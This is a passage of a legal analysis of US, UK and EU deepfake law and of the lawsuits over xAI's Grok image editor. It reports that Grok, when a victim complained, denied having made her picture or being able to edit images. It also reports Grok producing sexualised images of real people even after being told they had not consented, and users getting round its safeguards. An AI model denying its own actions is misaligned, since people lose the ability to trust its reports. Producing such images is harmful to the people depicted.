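Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Act, received 15 years. He had harassed several women and posted AI-generated images of boys from his community engaged in sex acts with their relatives. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, so his sentence is weak evidence of what someone would receive for publishing one fake of an adult. Police had arrested him before the federal charges, and he continued harassing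 his victims after they released him.

### Two federal bills and two state laws

Four other measures would let victims sue, or already do. The table compares them with the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

| Law and status | Who is liable | Mental state | Remedy | Protection for companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, in force | Publishers; platforms that fail to remove | Knowing publication, plus intent or harm; none for platforms, but they need a valid request | Prison and restitution; FTC penalties | No liability for good-faith removals |
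| DEFIANCE Act, passed by the Senate only | People who make, share or solicit and receive a sexual fake, or hold one intending to share it | Knowing conduct, and knowledge or reckless disregard of the lack of consent | $150,000 or $250,000, or actual damages and profits; deletion orders | No special safe harbour |
| NO FAKES Act, approved by a Senate committee | People who make a replica public; suppliers of tools aimed at specific people | Actual knowledge or wilful avoidance; for hosting platforms, a notice or court order | $5,000 to $750,000 per work or tool, or actual damages and profits | General-purpose tools; platforms that remove on notice |
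| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024 | People who publish an imitation; suppliers of tools mainly for unauthorised imitation | Knowledge for publishers; none stated for tool suppliers | Injunctions, damages and profits; also a misdemeanour | Exceptions for news, satire and similar uses, but no removal safe harbour |
| California's AB 621, in force since January 2026 | People who make and disclose sexual fakes; those who help them | Knew or should have known of the lack of consent; helpers must act knowingly or recklessly | Up to $50,000, or $250,000 for malice; public prosecutors can seek penalties | Suppliers have 30 days to stop after receiving evidence |

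The U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* would close two gaps in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It would let a woman sue someone who made a fake of her but never shared it, if he knew or recklessly disregarded that she had not consented and that making it was likely to harm her. It would also apply to pictures labeled as AI-generated. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, someone who adds such a label can at least argue that nobody would mistake the picture for a real one.

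A law against making a picture raises a harder First Amendment problem than a law against publishing one. According to Cole, an appeals court ruled in August 2026 that the Constitution protects the private possession of AI-generated child abuse images if they depict no real child. The exclusion of images of real children from that protection favours the DEFIANCE Act, which concerns only real, identifiable people.

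The bill could in principle apply to a company, since it allows claims against "any person" who knowingly produces a forgery. But a company whose image service runs automatically will deny knowing about any particular picture. The operator of an app that advertises undressing strangers would find this harder to deny. The bill doesn't amend Section 230, so a platform that only hosts users' pictures would probably keep its immunity.

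CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reports that the DEFIANCE Act was stalled in the House in mid-November, ten months after the Senate passed it. *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, a campaign page from the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, praises the bill for being narrow enough to protect speech from censorship. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

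The U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone a property right in realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance, whether or not the replicas are sexual. Donaldson (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that some senators had First Amendment concerns but expected to resolve them before a full vote. The bill's exceptions for news, documentaries, satire and parody don't apply to sexually explicit replicas. The bill would also count as an intellectual property law, which would remove the Section 230 defence.

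It covers far fewer toolmakers than the title suggests. A company would be liable for a tool only if the tool was primarily designed to imitate a "specifically identified individual" without permission, had little other commercial use, or was marketed for that purpose. Makers of other tools would not be liable for the replicas that users publish. The downloadable model variants that Hawkins and colleagues found, each built to depict one person, fit this definition closely. An app that can digitally undress anyone probably doesn't, because its maker had no particular person in mind. Congress could fix this by replacing "specifically identified individual" with "identifiable individuals".

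Tennessee's ELVIS Act, written mainly to protect musicians, has no such limit. It covers any tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. A nudification app fits that description well. A general voice-cloning service would argue that most of its customers copy voices with permission, so evidence of actual use could decide the case. The NO FAKES Act would leave the Tennessee law in place because it preserves state digital-replica laws that existed on 2 January 2025.

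California's AB 621 applies to the companies that keep a deepfake-pornography service running, as well as to the maker and the publisher. If a supplier continues to serve such a site for 30 days after receiving sufficient evidence about it, California presumes that the supplier is helping it break the law. The presumption is useful when the operator is anonymous and abroad but relies on an American payment processor or web host. A host may claim immunity under Section 230, but a payment processor has a weaker claim because handling card payments is not publishing.

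AB 621 may also affect model developers. A developer that runs its model on its own servers for a nudification app is arguably providing a service that keeps the app running, and it could cut off the app's access within a day. The developer of an open-weight model has no service to withdraw, because it supplies nothing after the download.

### Election fakes: speakers and platforms

None of these laws deals well with a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe. More than two dozen states have separate laws on election deepfakes, and most regulate the speaker, by requiring a label or by banning deceptive fakes in the weeks before a vote. California tried to regulate both speakers and platforms in 2024, but it lost in court on both, on different grounds.

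California's AB 2839 let candidates and others sue people who maliciously distributed materially deceptive election content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, challenged the law. Satirists could avoid liability by adding a label, but the required text was so large that it would have filled the screen in his video. Federal trial judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment.

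The platform law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label certain election fakes, generally within 72 hours of a report. In the same month, Mendez ruled that Section 230 barred California from enforcing it against the platforms that had sued, so he did not need to decide the First Amendment challenge. Congress could get around Section 230 by passing a federal removal law, but a law requiring platforms to delete political fakes would still face the same First Amendment objections as the speaker law.

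Minnesota makes it a crime to spread a deepfake shortly before an election in order to influence the result. The federal appeals court for the region declined to block that law in 2025, but on procedural grounds, so the decision doesn't show that the law is constitutional. The court found that Kohls faced no real threat of prosecution because he labelled his videos as parody, and that a state legislator who sued with him had waited too long.

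Rules about how calls are made have worked better than rules about what they say. Before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, the consultant Steve Kramer sent thousands of voters a call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to urge them not to vote. A jury acquitted him of state crimes in 2025. But the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for disguising the caller's number, and Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The commission did not have to decide whether the message was satire or whether it had changed any votes.

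### Sharing the loss from a cloned voice

A grandmother who sends $10,000 to a man imitating her grandson needs a refund more than a removal order. The NO FAKES Act probably wouldn't help, because a private phone call does not make the replica available to the public. Federal law generally requires American banks to refund electronic transfers that a customer did not authorise, but she authorised this one. A 2024 bill, the Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, would have extended refunds to people who were tricked into paying, and split the cost between the sender's bank and the recipient's.

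Since October 2024, Britain has normally required banks to refund customers who are tricked into sending money by ordinary bank transfer within the country. The refund is due within five business days. For a £10,000 transfer, the customer's bank could deduct up to £100, then recover half of the refund from the bank that received the money. If it deducted the full £100, each bank would bear £4,950. The limit is £85,000 per claim. Banks can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable to the fraud.

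Charging the receiving bank makes sense because it opened the fraudster's account and can see money arriving from strangers and leaving within minutes. But the scheme doesn't cover cash, gift cards, cryptocurrency or payments abroad, and fraudsters who imitate relatives often send a courier to collect cash. It also charges the voice-cloning company nothing, so the company has no new reason to check consent.

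In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed that platforms should reimburse banks for certain frauds if the platforms knew about fraudulent content and left it up. The same agreement would require banks to refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, but not those deceived by someone posing as their grandson. Australia passed a law in 2025 that will require banks, phone companies and platforms to take reasonable steps against scams and can make them compensate victims if they don't.

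The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is considering new rules on platforms' role in impersonation scams, according to a September 2026 notice carried by Newsroom America. The FTC is looking at advertising systems that may help scammers find victims. New rules could reduce fake celebrity investment advertisements but would not address scam phone calls.

### One picture on fifty accounts

Suppose 50 accounts spread a fake nude of a woman, and she finds the original post and sends the platform a valid request. Of the 50 accounts, 30 used the platform's share button, 10 uploaded the same file again, 6 uploaded cropped versions, and 4 posted it on other sites.

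| How the accounts spread it | Number | After one request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Shared the original post | 30 | Normally disappear with the original |
| Uploaded the same file | 10 | Disappear if the platform searches for identical copies |
| Uploaded a cropped version | 6 | Probably remain until she reports them |
| Posted on other sites | 4 | Remain until she contacts each site |

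One request therefore removes between 30 and 40 of the 50 posts, depending on how the platform reads "known identical copies". It could read the phrase as covering only copies it already knows about. A better reading would require it to search for others, because the Act also requires reasonable efforts to "identify" copies, and software can compare files easily. The Act does not clearly require the platform to block later uploads of the same picture.

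The NO FAKES Act would go further by requiring platforms for user uploads, after a notice, to remove later copies that match the picture's digital fingerprint, a code calculated from the file. The simplest fingerprints change completely when one pixel changes, so cropping the picture would defeat them. More tolerant ones survive small edits, but the bill lets platforms choose their method and requires near certainty that a match is correct. A platform that made no good-faith effort to follow the rules could owe $5,000 for each display or copy, up to $750,000 per work.

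A legal deadline probably makes platforms act. For a study published in 2024, researchers at the University of Michigan and elsewhere posted 50 AI-generated nudes of invented people on X, then reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 as nonconsensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright within about a day, but none of those reported for nudity within three weeks. Copyright law gave X a strong legal reason to remove pictures, while no federal law at the time required it to remove intimate ones. The test involved one platform and new accounts with few followers, so it doesn't show how X would treat a victim today.

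Even 48 hours is slow for a post that spreads quickly. A 2023 study estimated that half of a tweet's views come within about 80 minutes. Removal still keeps later viewers, including employers who search for the woman's name, from seeing the picture, but many of her colleagues may already have seen it. Removal can also destroy evidence, so before the pictures disappear, her lawyer should save the posts, their addresses and the account names, and ask the platform to preserve its records.

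Suing the 50 account holders would be slow, and most would not have the money to pay damages. Under the DEFIANCE Act, each could owe her $150,000, or $7.5 million in total, if she could find them and prove that they knew or recklessly disregarded that she had not consented.

The main drawback of fast removal is that false requests can take down lawful content. For example, an adult performer might publish a lawful photograph of herself, and a former partner might falsely claim to represent her and request its removal. The platform has two days to decide. If the FTC could collect the maximum penalty for every wrong refusal, refusing a request with only a 1 percent chance of being valid would carry an expected penalty of about $531. Removing the photograph costs almost nothing, and the Act protects removals made in good faith. The FTC must show that the platform failed to "reasonably comply",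 so the actual risk is lower, but the platform still has an incentive to remove the photograph.

The Act gives the performer no right to contest the removal and sets no penalty for the false request. The NO FAKES Act would provide both. Someone who knowingly lies in a notice, or does not consider in good faith whether it is justified, could owe at least $25,000. The performer could send a counter-notice, and the platform could restore the photograph after 14 days unless somebody sued. But the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade group, objects in *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* that a counter-notice needs a notarised physical signature and must include the performer's address and telephone number, which the platform would pass on to the person who complained. Disclosing those details could harm a performer with a stalker more than losing the photograph would.

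The EU's Digital Services Act handles disputes more fairly. Platforms must tell the person who posted the material why they removed it, and all but the smallest must offer a free appeal and suspend people who frequently send clearly unfounded complaints. Congress could add similar rights to the TAKE IT DOWN Act and keep the 48-hour deadline, so that pictures would still come down quickly. A performer could then have her own photograph restored without giving her address to the person who had it removed.

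## The Grok cases: the same facts under each set of rules

On 24 December 2025, X let all its users edit pictures with Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner, xAI. A user could reply to someone's photograph, tag @grok and describe a change, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. Almost at once, people began using it to make strangers appear undressed. Most of the lawsuits that followed blame xAI, but in one xAI is suing a user. As of early December 2026, none had produced a reported decision on the merits.

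### What the company built, and when

Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed in January for a South Carolina woman, gives the fullest public account of the product choices, but only from her side. According to the complaint, xAI launched Grok in 2023 as a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" its rivals reject. In July 2025 a senior employee wrote that xAI "urgently" needed people for its safety team. Eleven days later, the company released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode. A reporter asked it for pictures of Taylor Swift, without asking for nudity, and got topless videos.

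Within two weeks, on 15 August, a coalition of fifteen groups asked officials to investigate Grok Imagine, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). At that time Imagine was part of a separate app, and using real photographs took some extra effort. The December change put an image editor next to the photographs of everyone on X.

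xAI's own staff may also have warned it. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers a suit by Devin Kim, an engineer who says he complained repeatedly and was fired in September 2025, before a planned presentation to xAI's leaders. His allegations concern Grok's safety in general, so they would help the people depicted most if the presentation dealt with images.

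The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. It estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had posted and sorted it with the help of an AI classifier. About 65 percent of the sampled images were sexualised, and the researchers applied that share to the total.

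With a sample that large, chance alone would move the result by less than one percentage point, while the definition used matters much more. The Center counted realistic pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, and did not check whether the person existed or had agreed. The New York Times counted only sexualised images of women, and found that they made up at least 41 percent of 4.4 million images over nine days, or about 1.8 million. Neither figure is a count of victims, but if one in 100 of the Times's pictures showed a real woman who had not agreed, that would be 18,000 pictures.

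On 8 January, xAI limited image editing on X to paying subscribers. Berger Montague says in its complaint that requests "did not slow down", and cites an estimate of 1,500 sexual deepfakes an hour the next day. If the counts are comparable, that was a steep fall, because 3 million images in 11 days is more than 11,000 an hour. A week later, xAI said it would stop Grok from showing real people in revealing clothing in places where that is illegal. Reuters tested Grok in early February, after these changes, and got sexualised images even after telling it that the subjects had not consented, according to Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

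The company has changed its name twice during the litigation. Musk folded xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). It is now SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, but most of the cases still carry the name xAI.

### The American damages suits

Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January. Her claims include design defect, public nuisance and infliction of emotional distress. In answer to a Section 230 defence, she argues that material Grok generates and publishes is "xAI's own creation", The Verge reports. The company moved the case to federal court and filed its Texas countersuit over the user agreement the same day, according to Newsday.

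A judge refused St. Clair's request for an immediate order against further deepfakes, but told xAI to explain why the court should not grant one later (Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal*, 2026). Since then, the reported disputes have been about the transfer to Texas. St. Clair asked a federal appeals court to intervene, but in July the court refused to pause the transfer. She has called xAI's countersuit "jurisdictional bullying", and in August xAI asked the Texas court to let it proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

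St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that the terms of service don't apply because she is suing over images made without her consent, not over her own use of X. This distinction is sensible, because a woman without an account could suffer the same injury without having agreed to sue in Texas.

The women's class action, filed in San José on 23 January, has progressed further. Its first plaintiff, Jane Doe, posted a photograph of herself fully clothed and found the next day that Grok had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She reported it, and X at first refused to remove it. When she complained to Grok, it generated a reply denying that it had made the picture or could edit images. X took the picture down on the third day, after more than 100 people had seen it. She missed about five hours of work without pay.

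Her complaint makes eleven claims, including design defect, negligence, defamation and commercial use of her likeness. Most of the safer designs it proposes are familiar, such as filtering the training data, the prompts and the finished pictures. It also proposes two that are specific to Grok, which are stopping it from posting sexualised edits publicly and letting it delete its own posts when the person depicted asks. Both would have limited the harm even when a filter failed, with almost no effect on lawful editing.

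By July there were four plaintiffs, one of them a man. Another, a woman, alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child. xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to move the case to Texas, arguing that three of the four had clicked "Got it" on a notice about X's terms. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that Pitts let the plaintiffs keep their names secret. On 28 September he ruled that the case would stay in California.

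Three Tennessee plaintiffs brought the minors' class action in March. They allege that xAI installed no safeguards against sexual content involving minors, and that people altered real pictures of them and shared the results online, according to California Insider's *Tennessee Minors Sue Musk’s xAI, Alleging Grok Generated Sexually Explicit Images*. They want damages and an injunction. The Minnesota Attorney General (2026) reports that by the end of July the case had five child plaintiffs and two Arkansas families had sued separately.

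The minors avoid some of the legal problems the women face, because the First Amendment does not protect sexual abuse images of real children. But Stability AI is now also a defendant, so the minors will need evidence of which company's tool made each picture. Reports of the case mention no ruling on the merits.

### Jess Asato's claim in London

Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, sued xAI at the High Court on 3 June. Users had made pictures of her in a bikini and a video that she says shows her being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault. *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that she claims misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law, and wants damages and a formal acknowledgement that what happened was unlawful. She also wants the court to order permanent technical measures that stop Grok from making manipulated images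 of her.

In its written defence, which became public in November, the company says it removed the video and other images that broke its rules. It argues that reasonable people would recognise the rest as fictitious, so Asato can have no expectation of privacy in them. On data protection, it says it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts".

The company's privacy argument is stronger for a cartoonish picture than for a lifelike one. English courts can protect private information even if it is false, as the Court of Appeal held in *McKennitt v. Ash* (2006), so the company needs to show that the pictures were implausible and not merely untrue. The data protection argument depends on how much the company itself decided. Asato says the company has admitted that it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details", took images from across the internet and published the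 results from an account it controls. If that is an accurate summary of the defence, the admission will also help claimants in America, because a company that adds the graphic details has contributed to what makes the picture unlawful. The High Court has not yet ruled.

### Virginia and Oregon sue over the company's promises

On 23 November, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon filed the first suits by American states over Grok's images. Baltimore had brought a similar consumer-protection case in March. Both states are suing SpaceX, X Corp. and two companies that used to have xAI in their names, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026).

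Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards and how well they enforced them, and deliberately concealed risks. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) quotes the complaint as calling weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". Oregon goes further, arguing that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. X's safety team replied that X and Grok prohibit these images, that users deliberately bypassed the protections, and that the company has since tightened them.

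These suits avoid the disputes over products and distress, and Section 230 is a weak defence against a claim about a company's own promises. But Virginia's attorney general refers to the "millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X", which excludes a depicted woman who has never used the platform. Oregon's claim about the tool itself fits her situation better.

The penalties may be small. Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon up to $25,000, and Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic separately. At Oregon's maximum, ten violations would cost SpaceX $250,000, a trivial sum for the company, so an order requiring a working filter would matter much more.

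### xAI asks a user to cover its losses

In July xAI filed its own suit in Texas against Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old South Carolina man facing criminal charges of sexually exploiting minors. The company alleges that he opened several accounts and used "misleading prompts" to turn non-sexual photographs into child sexual abuse material, according to Quartz (2026). No court has reported a finding against him in the civil case. Citing an indemnity clause in its terms, xAI asks that Harwood pay whatever his alleged victims might recover from the company, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*.

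Even if xAI proves what Harwood did, it may not be able to collect from him. In August a California federal judge found that another Grok user had not agreed to xAI's terms, because he never had "reasonably conspicuous notice" of the clause in dispute (PPC Land). Harwood signed up repeatedly, which could make that argument harder for him. Texas law is another obstacle. Since *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987), it has not let a company make someone else pay for the company's own negligence unless the contract expressly says so, and a general promise to cover "any and all claims" is usually not enough. Harwood may also have too little money to cover a class action.

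In the suit, xAI argues more broadly that Grok is a "neutral tool, subject to user control". Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) calls this an awkward argument from a company that released a "Spicy Mode". The mode makes it hard to claim that sexual content was a surprise, but xAI can answer that it meant the mode for invented people. Musk wrote in January that Grok should allow upper-body nudity only of imaginary adults.

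Other design choices are harder to explain that way. Grok's account published the pictures itself. If Asato is right, the software also made users' requests more graphic. After the outcry, xAI first put the editor behind a paywall, which limited who could request pictures but not what Grok would make.

The women's complaint adds that xAI told Grok in its published instructions that it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless told otherwise. This was a default that other instructions could override, so the women's lawyers overstate it when they treat it as a command to make any deepfake a user wants. xAI may also say that different instructions governed the image editor.

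How neutral Grok was as a tool also depends on the request. If Harwood really spent his time deceiving a working filter, xAI has a fair argument that he caused the harm. That argument is much weaker when users openly asked Grok to put a stranger in a bikini and it did. Blaming users also supports the State's case in *X.AI v. Ellison*, the company's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban, where the State argues that xAI has no speech of its own to protect because users create the pictures.

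### One Grok picture at every step

Suppose that this month an X user replies to a stranger's holiday photo, tags Grok and asks it to show her in a transparent bikini. Grok's account posts a realistic picture in which her breasts are visible.

| Step | Likely answer | Disputed fact |
|---|---|---|
| Is Grok a product? | Arguable in the United States; yes under the EU Directive, for versions released after 9 December 2026 | Whether she objects to a missing safeguard or to the picture itself |
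| Was the design defective? | Probably | What a filter would have stopped, and how many lawful edits it would have blocked |
| Were the warnings inadequate? | Probably not, but false promises of safety are a separate wrong | What the company promised, and what its own tests showed |
| Which company is responsible? | xAI for the model and the editor, X Corp. for handling complaints | Which corporation made each decision |
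| What is the user's share? | Large, though in some states the company may have to pay it | Whether he asked plainly or deceived a working filter |
| Does the EU ban apply? | Yes, if Grok does this repeatedly and lacks reliable safeguards | How often Grok now fails in Europe |
| Does Minnesota's ban apply? | Yes, if the courts let the State enforce it | Whether a reasonable person would believe the body is hers |
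| Must X remove the picture? | Probably, within 48 hours of a valid request | Whether a breast seen through fabric counts as uncovered |

The design claim is strong but less simple than the complaints suggest. xAI has shown that it can restrict the editor by location. In January, thirty-five attorneys general proposed an inexpensive addition, which would let X users decide whether Grok may edit their content (Washington State Attorney General). That would protect photographs on X, but not ones that an abuser saved and uploaded himself.

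The industry's standard at the time is less clear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that tools from Google, OpenAI and xAI let users strip people in photos down to bikinis in 2025. In more recent tests by NPR, the Google and OpenAI chatbots refused the request "put her in a bikini", while a free version of Grok returned an error. The important evidence for Jane Doe's picture is what rival tools refused at the start of January, which the companies' internal records would show better than any later test.

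One corporate group controlled the whole chain, which leaves the question of which of its companies to sue. The women sued two xAI companies but not X Corp., so they blame xAI for failing to make Grok delete its posts. This focuses the case on the company that made the pictures and away from X's immunity as a host. SpaceX would be harder to hold liable for the January images, because it acquired xAI in February and a parent company is not normally liable just because it owns another.

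The EU ban, Minnesota's ban and the federal removal duty all came into force after January, so none of them makes the original release of the editor unlawful. But if an intimate picture from January remained online, X would still have to act on a valid removal request now.

Whether the bikini is opaque matters almost as much as the date. If it is, as it may have been in Jane Doe's picture, only Minnesota's ban might still apply, because the federal removal duty also requires uncovered intimate parts, sexual fluids or explicit conduct. Someone in her position therefore depends mostly on tort law, where she can cite her lost wages as a small economic loss.

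### If another company owned the app, or the model were open-weight

The next table covers the same picture, with one fact changed at a time. In the middle column, a separate company runs the app and sends each request to the developer's servers. In the right-hand column, the developer has published the model's weights, and the user makes the picture on his own computer. In both columns, the user then posts the picture on X.

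| Step | Another company owns the app | The model is open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Little change | Easier to argue, because people download and keep the model |
| Design | Depends on whether the developer's model makes the picture without the app's changes | Moves to the training data and the decision to publish |
| Warning | Becomes important: did the developer tell the app company what the model would do? | Weak, because the user already knows |
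| Company responsible | Splits between the two companies | The developer for flaws in the original model, the fine-tuner for flaws it added |
| User's share | Still large, and the two companies now blame each other too | Probably larger, especially if he disabled a safeguard |
| EU ban | Falls on the app company, usually under a national authority | May fall on nobody if the developer published only the weights |
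| Minnesota's ban, if enforceable | Falls on the app company and perhaps the developer | Unclear, because the developer no longer controls access |
| Removal duty | No change | No change |

If different companies own the model and the app, the developer benefits most in the dispute over which company is responsible, because it can try to rely on the component-parts rule. The depicted woman also loses two of her best arguments, since a stand-alone app that gives the picture only to the user has no public posts to prevent or delete. If the app company is small, she may need to prove her case against the developer to receive any money.

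More of the answers change when the model is open-weight. The claims against Stability AI in the minors' case could test the argument that cleaner training data would have prevented a particular picture.

She would also have much less evidence. On X, the user's request and Grok's reply appeared together in public, with the time and an account name. A man who makes the picture at home leaves no record with the developer, and a screenshot of his post doesn't show which model he used.
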